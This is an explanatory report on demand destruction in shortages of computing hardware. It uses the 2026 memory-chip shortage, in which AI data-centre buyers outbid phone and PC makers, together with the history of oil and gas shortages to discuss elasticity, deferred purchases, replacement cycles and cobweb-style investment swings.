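# Demand destruction in shortages of computing hardware

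## What demand destruction means and why hardware runs short

In 2026 the price of the memory chips used in every phone, computer and server rose to several times its earlier level. By October phone makers' memory costs had risen about 350 per cent in a year, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026), from the market-research firm IDC, and shipments of phones and PCs were falling steeply. Companies building data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) kept buying. AI customers have already secured about half of the available memory production, according to an IDC estimate in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026).

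Demand destruction is the energy trade's term for purchases that people don't make because a good has become too expensive or too scarce, as happened with the phones and PCs. Every long shortage involves some of it. Stocks can fill the gap for a while, but if new factories are years away, purchases have to fall to match supply.

### Two meanings of the term

Most of the recent talk of demand destruction concerns oil. The war that began on 28 February 2026, when Israel and the United States attacked Iran, choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for about a fifth of the world's oil. In April the International Energy Agency forecast that the world would consume about 80,000 barrels a day less in 2026 than in 2025, and attributed the fall to "demand destruction" (Axios, *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID*, 2026). A week later, *Iran War May Cut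 Oil Demand Now, But Boost It Later* (Bousso, 2026) used the phrase for a fall in consumption that had already reached about 4 million barrels a day, according to an estimate by Russell Hardy, chief executive of the trading house Vitol. Traders use "demand" to mean the quantity consumed, so any fall in consumption counts as demand destruction, even one that reverses the next month.

Even in this loose sense, demand destruction is hard to measure. Purchases that people did not make leave no record, so every figure depends on a guess about what they would otherwise have bought. Before the war, the IEA expected oil consumption to grow by 850,000 barrels a day in 2026. Measured against that forecast, the shortfall is 930,000 barrels a day, more than eleven times the year-on-year fall of 80,000.

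Ryan Kellogg, an energy economist at the University of Chicago, says in *Oil prices may be falling, but for the wrong reason* (Rogelberg, 2026) that people often use "demand destruction" for short-term market effects, though the term suits long-term ones better. He says true demand destruction occurs when a price spike changes consumers' long-run behaviour, so that even after prices fall "they're not going to consume as they used to."

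DTN's *What is Demand Destruction and Should We Be Worried?*, a blog post by a company that sells energy data, also defines demand destruction as permanent, and uses whale oil as an example. Kerosene made from petroleum was on sale by 1860 at little more than a third of whale oil's price, and it had taken over the market by the end of that decade. The example is slightly too simple, because whale oil's growing scarcity only partly explains why buyers switched to a cheaper product. In DTN's other example, people talked of demand destruction during the recession of 2008 and 2009, but petrol consumption recovered over the following decade and passed its old level.

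Catherine Wolfram, an energy economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls demand destruction "not a technical economics term" in World Trade Scanner's *Rising Oil Prices Trigger Fears of 'Demand Destruction'*. She has seen it used among oil traders and on the financial side of the industry. Because the term has no official definition, writers switch between the two senses, sometimes on the same page. In *American demand destruction*, RSM finds that demand destruction has already started among poorer American households, then warns of a "possible permanent destruction in demand". The word "permanent" would be redundant if the term already implied it. DNV's *The growing tail of oil demand destruction* applies the phrase to Americans driving less, and treats a faster move to electric cars as what matters in the long term.

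From here on, this report uses "demand destruction" in the broad sense, to mean any purchases that buyers do not make because of high prices or lack of supply. The broad sense is more practical while a shortage is still in progress, because nobody can yet tell which purchases will return. It includes both deferrals, which are purchases that buyers postpone until prices fall or supply returns, and lasting loss, which is demand that does not return when prices fall. Lasting loss corresponds to Kellogg's strict sense.

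Economists describe a lasting loss of demand as a shift of the demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price. If a town's drivers buy 1,000 litres of petrol a day at $1 a litre and 900 litres at $1.50, both points lie on the same curve. The town moves along that curve when the price rises, buying 100 litres less a day, and goes back to buying 1,000 litres when the price returns to $1.

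Suppose some drivers traded large cars for small ones while prices were high. When petrol returns to $1, the town buys only 950 litres a day. The demand curve has shifted, so the town now wants less petrol than before at any given price. At the peak, a trader would have counted 100 litres a day as destroyed, but only half of that is a lasting loss. The other half was a movement along the curve.

A drop in demand can still be called "lasting" only over a stated period. The small cars will wear out, and if petrol stays cheap, their owners may go back to large ones. Changes in law or technology tend to last longer than changes in taste.

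### What buyers do instead

When a price doubles, a buyer can wait, buy a lesser version, switch to something else, or give the product up. These choices can look much the same in shipment figures but have quite different effects later.

When a device still works, people most often respond to higher prices by waiting to replace it. Francisco Jeronimo, a vice-president at IDC, said in October 2026 that many people are keeping their current phones longer as higher prices reach the shops. Most of them will need a new phone eventually, so much of this demand destruction should turn out to be delayed purchases.

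Buying a lesser version is harder to see, because the number of devices sold need not change. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) predicted that the new top-end phones of 2026 would stay at 12 gigabytes of working memory instead of moving up to 16. A maker that does this sells as many phones as planned but buys a quarter less working memory for them. AI companies also accept lesser versions. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), a Chinese account of the October earnings call of the South Korean memory maker SK hynix, covers reports that some large customers were moving from twelve-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones. The company's managers explained that customers want to build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory, and that the same supply makes more stacks if each is shorter.

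Substitution ended demand for whale oil, and it is the response most likely to cause a lasting loss of demand, because someone who has bought an electric car or a different machine has little reason to switch back when the old product gets cheaper. Memory has few substitutes because a phone or a server cannot run without it. Buyers of finished devices have more options, such as a second-hand phone instead of a new one. Moving work from an office PC to a rented machine in a data centre is also a substitution, though the rented machine needs memory of its own.

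Other people give up on buying. TechSpot reports an IDC forecast that shipments of phones costing less than $200 will fall from 533 million in 2025 to roughly 180 million in 2027. Some of the missing buyers will keep an old phone, some will buy a more expensive one, and some will have no smartphone. The forecast doesn't distinguish between these groups, and only those who buy a more expensive phone still count toward total phone shipments.

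In *The Harm from Hormuz*, the economist Paul Krugman gives a different list for oil: people can switch to other energy sources, switch to activities that use less oil, or do less of everything, which means a slump. He leaves out postponement, which is reasonable for a fuel. A driver who skips a month of commuting by car does not make up the journeys later, so those fuel sales are lost even if the demand curve never moves, whereas someone who did not buy a phone in 2026 can still buy one in 2028.

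### Elasticity and durable goods

How far a price must rise before buyers cut back enough depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. In the town above, the price rose by 50 per cent and purchases fell by 10 per cent, so the elasticity is −10/50, or −0.2. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1.

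Inelastic demand makes shortages expensive. If supply drops by 10 per cent and elasticity is −0.2, the price has to rise by roughly half to remove 10 per cent of purchases. At −0.1, it has to double. Krugman made similar calculations for the closure of Hormuz and got oil prices from $99 to $372 a barrel, depending on how much supply was lost and how readily demand responded. Most buyers in such a market keep buying at the higher price. Wolfram finds this more worrying than the demand destruction itself, and points to the petrol, diesel and jet fuel that people still have to buy.

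Elasticity also changes with time. For fuels, it starts small and grows. Drivers can do little in the first month, but given a year or two they can buy a different car, and a country can shift towards other sources of energy. For durable goods, which owners use for years before replacing, the textbook rule is that elasticity starts large, because owners can keep using what they have, and shrinks as those goods wear out.

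Suppose every phone owner replaces their phone after three years, and a price rise persuades all of them to wait six months longer. Sellers lose half a year's sales, though every owner still has a phone. Whether those sales return depends on the replacement cycle, the time owners keep a device before buying its successor. If owners go back to a three-year cycle once prices fall, sellers get a burst of catch-up purchases, and the sales were only deferred. If owners find that three and a half years suits them, there is no burst and annual sales settle about a seventh lower, which is a lasting loss. When owners decide to wait, they may not know which they will do.

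Almost nobody wants memory for its own sake. Phone makers buy it because people buy phones, and it is only part of what a phone costs. In December 2025 IDC put memory at 15 to 20 per cent of the cost of parts in a mid-range phone and 10 to 15 per cent in an expensive one. If memory doubles in price and the maker passes that on, the phone's retail price might rise by 10 per cent. If phone sales then fall by 10 per cent, an elasticity of −1, the maker also buys 10 per cent less memory. The price of memory has risen by 100 per cent, so the elasticity of demand for memory is only −0.1. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and the real ones vary by phone and by country. When a component makes up a small part of a finished product's price, its own price has to rise a long way to reduce demand much.

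In February 2026, *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm that follows chip prices, forecast that contract prices for the main type of working memory would rise 90 to 95 per cent in a single quarter. Large buyers negotiate these prices, usually by the quarter. By July, TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) judged that PC and phone customers were "reaching their affordability limit", and expected the next quarterly rise to slow to between 13 and 18 per cent. Part of that slowdown is arithmetic, since the same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a higher price. But prices were still rising after phone and PC makers had begun to buy less, which means other buyers were taking the memory they left.

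### The chips and their makers

DRAM is the fast working memory in computers, phones and servers. It holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh its contents many times a second and loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash, the storage memory in phones and solid-state drives, is slower but keeps its contents without power. A phone advertised with 12 gigabytes of memory and 256 gigabytes of storage has 12 gigabytes of DRAM and 256 gigabytes of NAND flash.

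High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips wired together vertically and mounted beside an AI processor, which can read data from it far faster than from ordinary memory modules. HBM needs more factory capacity per bit than ordinary DRAM.

Samsung Electronics and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate DRAM. In the last quarter of 2025 Samsung regained first place by revenue and Micron came third with a 22.4 per cent share, according to TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. Taiwanese firms such as Nanya make mostly older types of DRAM, and have been filling gaps that the big three left as they moved to newer types. CXMT is the main Chinese competitor. The big three also make NAND flash, as do Kioxia of Japan and its American partner Sandisk.

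The same few companies supply both phones and AI data centres, so the two groups of buyers compete for the same factories. Each silicon wafer, a thin disc, yields many chips, and a wafer used for HBM cannot also be used for phone memory. IDC calls this a zero-sum game and thinks the reallocation of wafers may be permanent. It still forecast that supply would grow in 2026, by 16 per cent for DRAM and 17 per cent for NAND flash, both below the historical norm. Hardware ran short because AI demand grew faster than supply, and because makers put their factory space and money into the products that earn them most.

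More factories would end the shortage, but a new memory factory takes years to build and equip. The supply lag is the time between a decision to build capacity and the first output from it. TechSpot reports that IDC expects new capacity to bring some relief in the second half of 2028, with much of the extra output going to AI and server customers first. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*).

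The lag also makes the difference between deferred demand and lasting loss important to the makers. A company that approves a factory today has to guess how many phone and PC buyers will have returned by the time the factory opens. Guessing too low prolongs the shortage, and guessing too high leads to a glut. The accounts that follow, from oil in 1973 to memory in 2026, therefore cover which buyers cut back, how much of the demand returned, and what happened to supply in the meantime.

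## How a shortage clears before new capacity arrives

When buyers compete for a fixed supply of hardware, those who respond most to price lose the most.

### Two groups of buyers

In a simplified example, a market can supply at most 100 units of memory a year. At a price of 1, makers of consumer phones and PCs buy 60 units and AI companies buy the other 40. Then AI companies' demand jumps to 60 units at the same price. Together the two groups now want 120 units, so the price has to rise until they want only 100.

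Suppose consumers' elasticity is −0.8 and AI companies' is −0.1. These figures are illustrative. If they hold at every price, each group buys 60 units multiplied by the price raised to the power of its elasticity, and the market clears when:

60 × P^(−0.8) + 60 × P^(−0.1) = 100

The market clears at a price of about 1.54, with consumers buying 42.5 units and AI companies 57.5. Each group wanted 60 units at the old price, so consumers give up 17.5 units and AI companies only 2.5. Consumers spend about 9 per cent more than before the shortage and get 29 per cent less memory.

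If consumers responded to price as little as AI companies do, with an elasticity of −0.1 for both, the price would have to rise to about 6.2 times its original level (1.2^10), and each group would give up 10 units. AI companies pay only 1.54 times the original price because consumers cut their purchases more when the price rises.

Consumers can only leave once, though. The table continues the example, adding another 20 units to AI companies' demand in each row.

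| AI demand at the old price | Clearing price | Consumers buy | AI companies buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 1.54 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| 80 | 2.66 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 5.41 | 15.5 | 84.5 |

The price rises by 54 per cent, then by 73 per cent, and then doubles. The market's elasticity is the average of the two groups' elasticities, weighted by how much each buys. It is about −0.4 when consumers buy 42.5 units and only −0.2 when they buy 15.5. Hardware can therefore become much more expensive in a shortage that looked manageable, even if demand grows no faster than before.

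Besides setting prices, suppliers influence who gets scarce memory by choosing which customers to serve, known as allocation, and by signing long-term agreements. If contracts guaranteed AI companies their full 60 units in the second row, consumers would be left with the other 40, and the price they pay would rise to 1.66.

### Demand for a part

Phone and PC makers want memory only because consumers want phones and PCs. Alfred Marshall called such demand indirect in *Principles of Economics* (1890), and economists now call it derived demand.

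The elasticity of demand for a part is roughly its share of the device's cost times the elasticity of demand for the device. If memory accounts for $15 of the $100 cost of a phone's parts, and the elasticity of demand for phones is −1, the elasticity of demand for memory is −0.15.

If the price of memory triples, the phone's memory costs $45 and its parts cost $130, so memory's share grows from 15 to 35 per cent. A further 10 per cent rise in the price of memory then adds 3.5 per cent to the cost of the parts, and the elasticity is −0.35. Buyers become more sensitive to the price of memory as it climbs, even if they seemed indifferent to it at the start of the shortage. Over the whole tripling, phone sales fall by 23 per cent, an average elasticity of −0.24.

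These shares are close to what analysts have reported. *Demand Destruction*, a newsletter post for technology investors that collects other firms' figures, puts memory's share of a phone's component cost at about 15 per cent before the shortage and 35 per cent after the first large price rises. For notebook computers, the share rose from below 10 per cent to above 20. In October 2026, IDC put the rise in phone makers' memory costs at 350 per cent. That rise would take memory's share from 15 per cent to 44 per cent in a phone that kept the same amount of memory.

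The formula assumes that a phone's retail price rises in proportion to the cost of its parts, which probably overstates the increase. A phone with $100 of parts might sell for $200 once the maker has paid for assembly and distribution and taken a profit. If the parts cost $30 more and the maker adds only that $30 to the retail price, the price rises by 15 per cent, and sales fall by 13 per cent instead of 23.

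Makers with large profit margins can absorb some of the increase, as Apple has done according to *Demand Destruction*. Makers of cheap phones don't have those margins. The post argues that phones priced below about $250 are no longer profitable, so makers stop offering them. When a maker drops a model, all of that model's demand for memory disappears at once, including demand from buyers who would have paid a little more. Real demand therefore falls in steps rather than along the formula's smooth curve.

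Makers can also fit less memory in each device. If the maker of the $100 phone responds to the tripled price by cutting memory from 12 gigabytes to 8, memory costs $30 instead of $45, and the parts cost $115. Phone sales fall by only 13 per cent, assuming buyers don't mind the smaller memory. But each phone contains a third less memory, so the maker buys 42 per cent less of it. The elasticity of demand for memory has doubled to about −0.5, though the maker loses fewer phone sales than if it had kept 12 gigabytes in each phone.

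Device makers can offset higher memory prices by fitting less memory, but only up to a point. Cutting memory by a third fully offsets a price rise of 50 per cent, but to offset a tripling, the maker would have to cut 12 gigabytes to 4, and many buyers would notice. *Demand Destruction* puts the limit more roughly, saying that lower specifications work well when costs rise by 20 per cent but not when they double.

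Marshall also described joint demand, in which several things go into one product. When a memory shortage reduces the number of phones made, phone makers also need fewer processors and screens. *Demand Destruction* reports that MediaTek and Qualcomm, which design phone processors, cut their orders for one generation of chips from the manufacturer TSMC by about 15 per cent. The memory shortage had reduced demand for processors, even though processors were not scarce.

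Even if phones come with less memory, consumers' elasticity in this example reaches only −0.5, compared with −0.8 in the two-group market. That market would clear at a price of about 1.9 if consumers' elasticity were −0.5, and at almost 3 if it were −0.24. Consumers may be more sensitive to phone prices than the example assumes, and they can also delay buying.

### When owners wait

Most people who buy a computer already have one, and if it still works, they can choose when to replace it. *A Dynamic Model of Consumer Replacement Cycles in the PC Processor Industry* (Gordon, 2009) cites figures showing that replacements made up 82 per cent of computer sales and 63 per cent of mobile phone sales in 2004.

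An owner waits a year to replace a computer if the expected saving is more than the extra value of having the new machine for that year. Suppose a laptop costs $1,200 during a shortage and the owner expects it to cost $950 a year later. If having the new laptop in the meantime would be worth $150, the owner waits, because the expected saving is $250.

If the owner expects the laptop still to cost $1,200 in a year, waiting saves nothing, so under the rule the owner should buy now. The owner should also buy now if the price will take two years to fall to $950, because waiting would mean giving up $150 of value in the first year and perhaps $200 in the second, as the old laptop gets slower, to save only $250. People therefore have less reason to wait out a long shortage than a short one.

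The rule can also lead people to buy sooner. Computers usually get cheaper or better every year, which is a reason to wait. If a laptop is $1,000 now and likely to be $850 next year, an owner whose old one is good enough that a new one would add only $100 of value in a year will wait. But if the owner learns that memory is getting scarce and now expects a price of $1,200 next year, waiting would mean paying $200 more and losing $100 of use, so the owner buys at once.

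Device makers did much the same when the memory shortage began. *Demand Destruction* quotes IDC as finding that PC shipments rose strongly in the last quarter of 2025 and stayed high in early 2026, because makers were rushing to ship machines before the full price increase reached them. Early in a shortage, this kind of buying adds to demand just when supply is tightest. Some of the later fall in sales then results from the rush rather than from high prices, since people who have just bought a laptop do not need another.

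There is some evidence that buyers of electronics look ahead in this way. Gordon studied desktop PC processors in the United States from 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD had about 95 per cent of the market. No one had recorded individual replacement decisions, so Gordon inferred them by comparing processor sales with surveys of which processors households owned. Any sales in a period beyond the growth in the number of owners must be replacements, and the surveys show which older processors disappeared.

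Gordon then estimated two versions of a model of these choices, one in which buyers consider future prices and quality and one in which they consider only the present. Price elasticities were 30 to 40 per cent smaller in the second version, which suggests that a model without foresight understates how strongly buyers respond. These elasticities are for permanent changes in the price of a single firm's processors, so they can't be used as the elasticity of the whole PC market.

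Buyers who postpone a purchase sometimes return quickly. Gowrisankaran and Rysman (2012), in *Dynamics of Consumer Demand for New Durable Goods*, estimated how a temporary rise in all camcorder prices would affect sales. The price elasticity of sales was about 25 per cent smaller over a year than over a month. This is consistent with some buyers waiting and then returning within the year, though most of the initial effect remained. The result may not carry over to a shortage of computing hardware, because camcorders were improving fast and getting cheaper at the time, and a brief price rise is much milder than a shortage of several years.

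### Longer replacement cycles

The waiting rule applies to people who expect prices to fall, but people who expect prices to stay high also have a reason to keep old machines, because higher prices make it worth using each machine for longer. A computer that lasts five years costs its owner $200 a year if it sells for $1,000 and $300 a year if it sells for $1,500. Someone who expects a new computer to be worth an average of $250 a year more than the old one will buy at $1,000, but at $1,500 will wait until the old one has fallen further behind.

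A small increase in how long people keep their machines has a large effect on sales. Suppose people own 400 million machines and replace each after four years, so sellers sell 100 million a year. If owners start keeping their machines for five years, average sales fall to 80 million a year for as long as the five-year cycle lasts, even though just as many people own a machine as before.

If the replacement cycle later shortens to four years, sales jump to 160 million in the first year, because the 80 million machines in their fifth year are all overdue and another 80 million turn four during the next twelve months. Sales then drop back to 80 million a year for three years, until the machines bought in the first year are due for replacement and sales peak again. The average over those four years is 100 million a year. In practice, owners replace their machines at different times, so the later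 peaks are flatter.

The size of the burst depends on how many machines are overdue when the cycle shortens, not on how long the shortage lasted. If sales run at 80 million a year instead of 100 million for ten years, sellers lose 200 million sales. The burst is 60 million above the old level, so it recovers at most 60 million of those sales. The share that is never recovered grows with the time owners spend on the longer cycle.

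*Demand Destruction* claims that demand in a replacement market does not come back at all, because "the replacement cycle just gets longer." That is right while prices stay high. If prices fall and owners return to their old replacement schedule, they will still need to replace the overdue machines.

Whether owners go back to their old habits is harder to predict, because replacement cycles also change for reasons unrelated to shortages. Gordon estimated that the average cycle for PC processors lengthened from 2.7 years before 1999 to 3.7 years afterwards, while computers were getting faster and cheaper. Each improvement mattered less to people who already had a good enough machine. In a simulation, speeding up technical progress by half shortened the cycle by 38 per cent in 1995 but by only 23 per cent in 2003. If phone owners keep their phones for longer in 2026, some of that increase may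 have happened without the shortage and will not reverse when memory gets cheaper.

Fitting less memory in each device could add to the effect. In Gordon's model, owners replace a computer because new ones are better, not because the old one wears out. A phone maker that holds memory at 12 gigabytes to save money also gives owners less reason to upgrade, and loses some sales as a result. The earlier calculation left out these lost sales.

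Gordon's estimates also show that purchases bunch together. In 2000, about 60 per cent of owners had bought their computer within the past two years. By 2004, many more had one that was about three years old. Since owners replaced their computers about every three and a half years on average, Gordon expected a large number of replacements from 2005. Sales in 2004 alone would not have shown a chip maker that these replacements were coming, so the age of the machines people own is a better guide to postponed demand.

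### Supply that follows old prices

Because of the supply lag, chip makers decide how much to build at one price and sell the output at another, as farmers do with pigs. In 1930 the economists Umberto Ricci, Jan Tinbergen and Henry Schultz independently worked out what happens in such a market (Poitras, 2023, *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*). Kaldor (1934), in *A Classificatory Note on the Determinateness of Equilibrium*, named the theory after the cobweb that the path of prices and quantities resembles on a supply-and-demand diagram. *The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) is the best-known early summary.

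In the cobweb model, buyers respond to today's price, but output depends on the price one supply lag earlier. In this example, the normal price is $10 and normal output is 100 units. Buyers purchase 200 − 10P units at a price of P. Makers produce 20 units plus 8 units for every dollar of the previous period's price, where one period is one supply lag.

Now an accident cuts output to 50 units for one period, and the price goes to $15. Makers assume that $15 will last and build capacity for 140 units. When that output arrives, the price has to fall to $6 for buyers to take it all. At $6, makers plan for only 68 units, and the next price is $13.20. The price keeps swinging above and below $10, but each swing is a fifth smaller than the last.

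The swings depend on how strongly makers and buyers respond to price. Let *s* be the number of units makers add for each extra dollar, and *d* the number buyers drop. Each period, the gap between the price and its normal level is −s/d times the previous gap. In the example, *s* is 8 and *d* is 10, so each gap is −0.8 times the one before. The market settles only if *s* is smaller than *d*. The table compares three values of *s*, with *d* fixed at 10.

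| Period | Price if s = 8 | Price if s = 10 | Price if s = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| 1 | $6.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 2 | $13.20 | $15.00 | $17.20 |
| 3 | $7.44 | $5.00 | $1.36 |

Small errors in measuring the slopes can change whether the swings grow or shrink. Poitras describes how Henry Moore, an American pioneer of economic statistics, estimated supply and demand for potatoes in the 1920s. In one version of the estimates, *s* is 0.801 and *d* is 0.702, so every swing would be 14 per cent larger than the one before it. Moore had thought the market was stable. Ricci pointed out that it wasn't, but that slightly different numbers for supply would have made it stable.

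Markets with ever-growing swings cannot last. In the last column of the table, makers build in period 0 expecting a price of $15 and sell at $4. Norman Buchanan, an economist writing in 1939, showed that producers' losses must exceed their profits in such a market, so they would eventually run out of money or change their behaviour. According to Poitras, Kaldor objected instead that the model leaves out how quickly each side can adjust. If buyers have three years to find alternatives rather than three months, *d* is larger and the swings are smaller.

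Memory also differs from pigs because its factories last for many years. A farmer can breed fewer pigs next season, but a chip maker that has built too much capacity will usually keep running it as long as the price covers operating costs. A glut can therefore outlast a single supply lag, which is one reason for makers to delay building until they are surer of demand.

Deferral changes the cobweb in two ways. Suppose buyers respond to the accident in the example by postponing purchases of 20 units. With 50 units for sale, the price peaks at $13 instead of $15. Makers see the lower price and build capacity for 124 units instead of 140. The effect of opening that capacity depends on what became of the 20 postponed purchases.

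| What buyers do | Peak price | New output | Price when it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody postpones | $15.00 | 140 | $6.00 |
| They postpone 20 units and buy them later, on top of normal demand | $13.00 | 124 | $9.60 |
| They skip 20 units once, then resume normal buying | $13.00 | 124 | $7.60 |
| They buy 20 units less from then on | $13.00 | 124 | $5.60 |

If buyers eventually make the purchases they postponed, deferral is good for almost everyone. The peak price is lower, makers build less, and the returning buyers absorb most of the extra output. If they never make those purchases, the price drops to $5.60, lower than if nobody had postponed anything. The price peaks at $13 in either case, so makers can't tell from it whether the buyers will return.

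Too much deferral can also start a second shortage. If buyers postpone 40 units, the price peaks at only $11, and makers build for 108 units. When all 40 postponed units of demand return, the price rises to $13.20, higher than during the original shortage. Similarly, in the two-group market, the consumers who hold the price at 1.54 instead of 6.2 also remove most of the reward for building new factories. Duplicate orders can instead lead makers to build too much, because they make demand look larger than it is.

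### What investors can foresee

The weakest part of the cobweb model is its assumption that makers expect today's price to last. A maker who had been through one glut would surely expect another. The economist John Muth generalized this argument in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961). If a simple theory could predict prices much better than the firms in a market, anyone who knew the theory could make money by holding inventory, running a firm or selling forecasts. People would do so until firms' expectations were, on average, as good as the theory's predictions, and Muth called such expectations rational.

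In the cobweb example without deferral, rational makers would know that the accident was temporary, so they would ignore the $15 price and build for 100 units. The price would go straight back to $10.

Muth also showed that well-informed people who hold stocks make prices steadier, because they buy when the commodity is cheap and sell when it is expensive. He noted that for durable goods, household stocks may matter too. The phones and PCs that people already own work a bit like such a stock. Owners use it up when they put off replacing their machines, and rebuild it when they buy again.

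The evidence from farming mostly supports Muth. In a simple cobweb, prices peak once every two supply lags, but Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler found in 1935 that pig prices peaked less often than that. Farmers also forecast prices better than they would have by assuming that current prices would last. Random events such as bad weather can produce fairly regular cycles by themselves, so a regular cycle doesn't prove that producers keep making the same mistake. Muth warned against drawing strong conclusions from cycle lengths, since one unusual season can affect the next.

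Shipowners, whose equipment is expensive and long-lived, look less rational. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when dry bulk ships earn a lot, their owners pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones, and then earn poor returns. They argue that owners expect high demand to last longer than it does and partly ignore the ships their competitors are ordering. In the cobweb example, makers halfway between the two views would expect a price of $12.50 after the accident. They would build capacity for 120 units, and the price would fall to $8, leaving a milder glut.

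Memory may lie somewhere between these cases. Each of the three big DRAM makers can watch the others' building plans more easily than a shipowner can follow hundreds of rivals. Each also knows that a large new factory will lower the price of its own chips. Ezekiel's version of the theory, by contrast, assumes that no producer is big enough to affect the market. Both facts about DRAM makers make heavy overbuilding less likely than in shipping.

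Even fully rational makers would have to guess how many buyers will return. If they knew that the 20 postponed units would come back on top of normal demand, they would build for about 109 units, and the price would be $11.11. If they knew that buyers would want 20 fewer units from then on, they would build for about 91, and the price would be $8.89. If both outcomes seem equally likely, the best they can do is build for 100. The price is then $12 if demand turns out high and $8 if it turns out low, although nobody has made a mistake that a better-informed investor could have profited from.

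## Oil after 1973, German gas in 2022, oil in 2026

Energy shortages give the longest record of what happens to demand after prices fall. Much of the oil demand that disappeared after 1973 never returned. Germany cut its gas consumption by a fifth in 2022, and economists still disagree about how much lasting damage that did. Oil is scarce again in 2026, and the IEA expects most of the lost consumption to return in 2027, though mainly as raw material for plastics rather than in transport.

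### Oil from 1973 to 1985

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling to the United States. Crude oil cost about three and a half times as much in 1974 as in 1973. The price then rose slowly until the Iranian revolution of 1979, after which it more than doubled. The figures below are rounded from BP's statistical review of world energy and, for American consumption, from the US Energy Information Administration.

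| Year | Crude price per barrel | World consumption (million barrels a day) | US consumption (million barrels a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $3 | 56 | 17.3 |
| 1975 | $12 | 54 | 16.3 |
| 1978 | $14 | 63 | 18.8 |
| 1980 | $37 | 61 | 17.1 |
| 1983 | $30 | 58 | 15.2 |
| 1985 | $28 | 59 | 15.7 |
| 1986 | $14 | 61 | 16.3 |

World oil consumption dipped for two years after the first shock, then passed its old level in 1976 as economies started growing again. After the second shock, it fell for four years. By 1983, Americans were using 19 per cent less oil than in 1978.

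Some of the decline in oil use was immediate. Americans drove 2 to 3 per cent fewer miles in 1974, and recessions after both shocks reduced the need for fuel in factories and freight. Those savings faded when the economy recovered. The larger savings took years because they required different cars, boilers and power stations.

Liddle and Huntington (2020), in *Prices, Income and Energy Demand*, describe energy use as the result of deciding what equipment to buy and how much to run it. Economists often estimate the quick and slow responses to changes in prices and incomes together, by assuming that each year's consumption depends on prices, incomes and the previous year's consumption.

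Suppose a 1 per cent price rise cuts consumption by 0.05 per cent in the first year, and 90 per cent of each year's consumption level carries over into the next. The short-run elasticity is −0.05, and the long-run elasticity is −0.05 / (1 − 0.9), or −0.5. Half of the full effect would take about seven years to appear.

Liddle and Huntington provide a rough benchmark by fitting a single equation to the world's energy use per person from 1971 to 2014. In their equation, a 1 per cent rise in energy prices is associated with 0.34 per cent less energy use per person, and a 1 per cent rise in income with 0.66 per cent more. A recession and a price rise can therefore reduce consumption at the same time, and anyone who looks only at prices will overestimate how much of the fall they caused.

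American petrol use is an example of the slow response. Between 1978 and 1985 the distance people drove rose by about 15 per cent, while petrol consumption fell from 7.4 to 6.8 million barrels a day, or roughly a fifth less petrol per mile. High prices encouraged people to buy smaller cars, as did the fuel-economy standards for new cars that Congress set in 1975. These rose from 18 miles per gallon for 1978 models to 27.5 for 1985 models. Since prices and standards both encouraged lower consumption, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

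Power stations saved more oil than motorists did. American utilities burned about 1.7 million barrels a day in 1978 and 0.5 million in 1985, as they switched to coal and nuclear power. That was about two-fifths of the fall in American oil consumption over those years, compared with a fifth for petrol. France, which generated around two-fifths of its electricity from oil in 1973, built enough nuclear reactors to replace nearly all of that oil.

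### Why cheap oil did not restore demand

The economists Joyce Dargay and Dermot Gately showed in several papers in the 1990s that buyers did not go back to their old consumption when oil became cheap again, as they would have if they had only moved along a fixed demand curve. Demand that falls when prices rise and only partly recovers when prices fall is called imperfectly reversible.

To measure this, Dargay and Gately split the oil price into three running totals. One rises whenever the price sets a new record, another adds up all the price cuts, and the last adds up the rises that stay below the old record. Together they make up the actual price, and a statistical model can estimate a separate elasticity for each. In *The Imperfect Price-Reversibility of World Oil Demand* (1993), Gately concluded that demand responded perhaps only a fifth as much to the price cuts of the 1980s as to the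 rises of the 1970s.

To illustrate that ratio, suppose the world buys 100 units of oil at $10 each, and the long-run elasticity is −0.5 for price rises to a new record and −0.1 for price cuts. If the price triples to $30, consumption eventually falls to 58 units. If the price then returns to $10, consumption recovers to only 64 units, a lasting loss of 36.

A family that insulated its house in 1980 had no reason to remove the insulation when oil prices fell in 1986. Utilities kept running the nuclear reactors they had built, since they had already paid for construction and the fuel was cheap. Engineers still knew how to build efficient engines. American fuel-economy rules stayed in force after petrol prices fell, although the government relaxed them slightly for 1986 models.

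James Griffin and Craig Schulman objected in *Price Asymmetry in Energy Demand Models* (2005) that this pattern may reflect technical progress. Equipment tends to become more efficient every year, whatever the price of energy. In a model without a separate measure of progress, the resulting savings look like a response to price when prices are rising. When prices are falling, the same progress offsets some of the recovery in demand, so buyers seem to respond less. Once Griffin and Schulman allowed for changes common to all countries each year, the evidence for asymmetry largely disappeared. Their objection is hard to settle because high prices also encourage engineers to look for savings, so the price shocks may have caused part of the progress.

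Liddle and Huntington's equation includes a rough allowance for a permanent change in energy use. After energy prices peaked in 1982, the world used about 4 per cent less energy than prices and incomes alone would predict. The lasting loss of oil demand must have been larger, because this estimate covers all energy and so misses people who switched from oil to coal or nuclear power without using less energy. The equation's errors are strongly correlated from one year to the next, which makes it less reliable than it looks.

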